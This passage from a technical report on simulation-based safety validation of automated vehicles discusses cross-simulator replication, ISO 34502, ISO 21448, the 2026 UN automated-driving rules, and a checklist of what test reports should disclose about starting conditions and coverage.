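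A failure is more credible when two simulators reproduce it, but it still might not happen on a road, since both may share an unrealistic assumption. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real, because that simulator may model the relevant sensor better. The tester should list such failures separately instead of deleting them. Replication also can't reveal starting conditions that are missing from both simulators. If both start every car at rest, they may agree on every result without testing a car that approaches a stopped one at high speed.

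### What standards and UN rules require

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, covers automated driving on motorways. It derives critical scenarios from problems with perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control, and focuses on crashes that a developer could reasonably foresee and a system could prevent. A tester who follows it has to search systematically for dangerous starting conditions and can't rely on a simulator's defaults.

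ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when no component has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe ISO 21448 and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, as frameworks for defining and measuring coverage. ISO 21448 sets no universal coverage percentage, so developers must choose and justify their own criteria.

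The UN adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which summarizes one of the two legal texts, lists validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, a documented safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. The safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. UN News adds that manufacturers need audited safety management systems for the system's full life cycle. The parallel text, UN Regulation 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles and some small four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

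According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a draft guidance document for both texts covers ordinary, critical and failure situations, operational design domains and the credibility of simulations. These summaries include no coverage score that a manufacturer must reach. A manufacturer could easily meet a single required percentage by choosing a convenient denominator. An assessor can judge the safety case better from a description of the starting conditions and of the situations the test left out.

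### What a report should state about its starts

1. The simulator, its version, the full configuration and every change from the defaults.
2. The range and distribution of each start variable, the links between variables, and how the tester checked them against actual resets.
3. The starts that the test could not produce, with their share of real driving if data exist.
4. The source of the road probabilities, including the place, the hours of driving, the conditions and the number of dangerous cases recorded.
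5. The number of different starts, separately from the number of runs.
6. The runs and failures for each group of starts, with the raw rate, the weighted rate and a 95% upper limit, including for groups without failures.
7. The number of starts that the simulator or the tester rejected, delayed or changed, and the reasons.
8. The reaction time, braking and friction used to decide which crashes were avoidable, and the impact speeds in the others.
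9. Every coverage score with its denominator, for pairs and larger combinations as well as single values, and with requested conditions separate from those that occurred.
10. The length of the episodes, the behaviour of other road users, the sensor noise, and the smallest gap and shortest time to collision reached.
11. For a search, the seed scenarios, the ranges, the scoring formula, the number of runs and the number of different kinds of failure.
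12. The share of failures that recurred in repeated runs and in a second simulator.
13. The exact start state and random seed of every failure, in a file that another tester can run.
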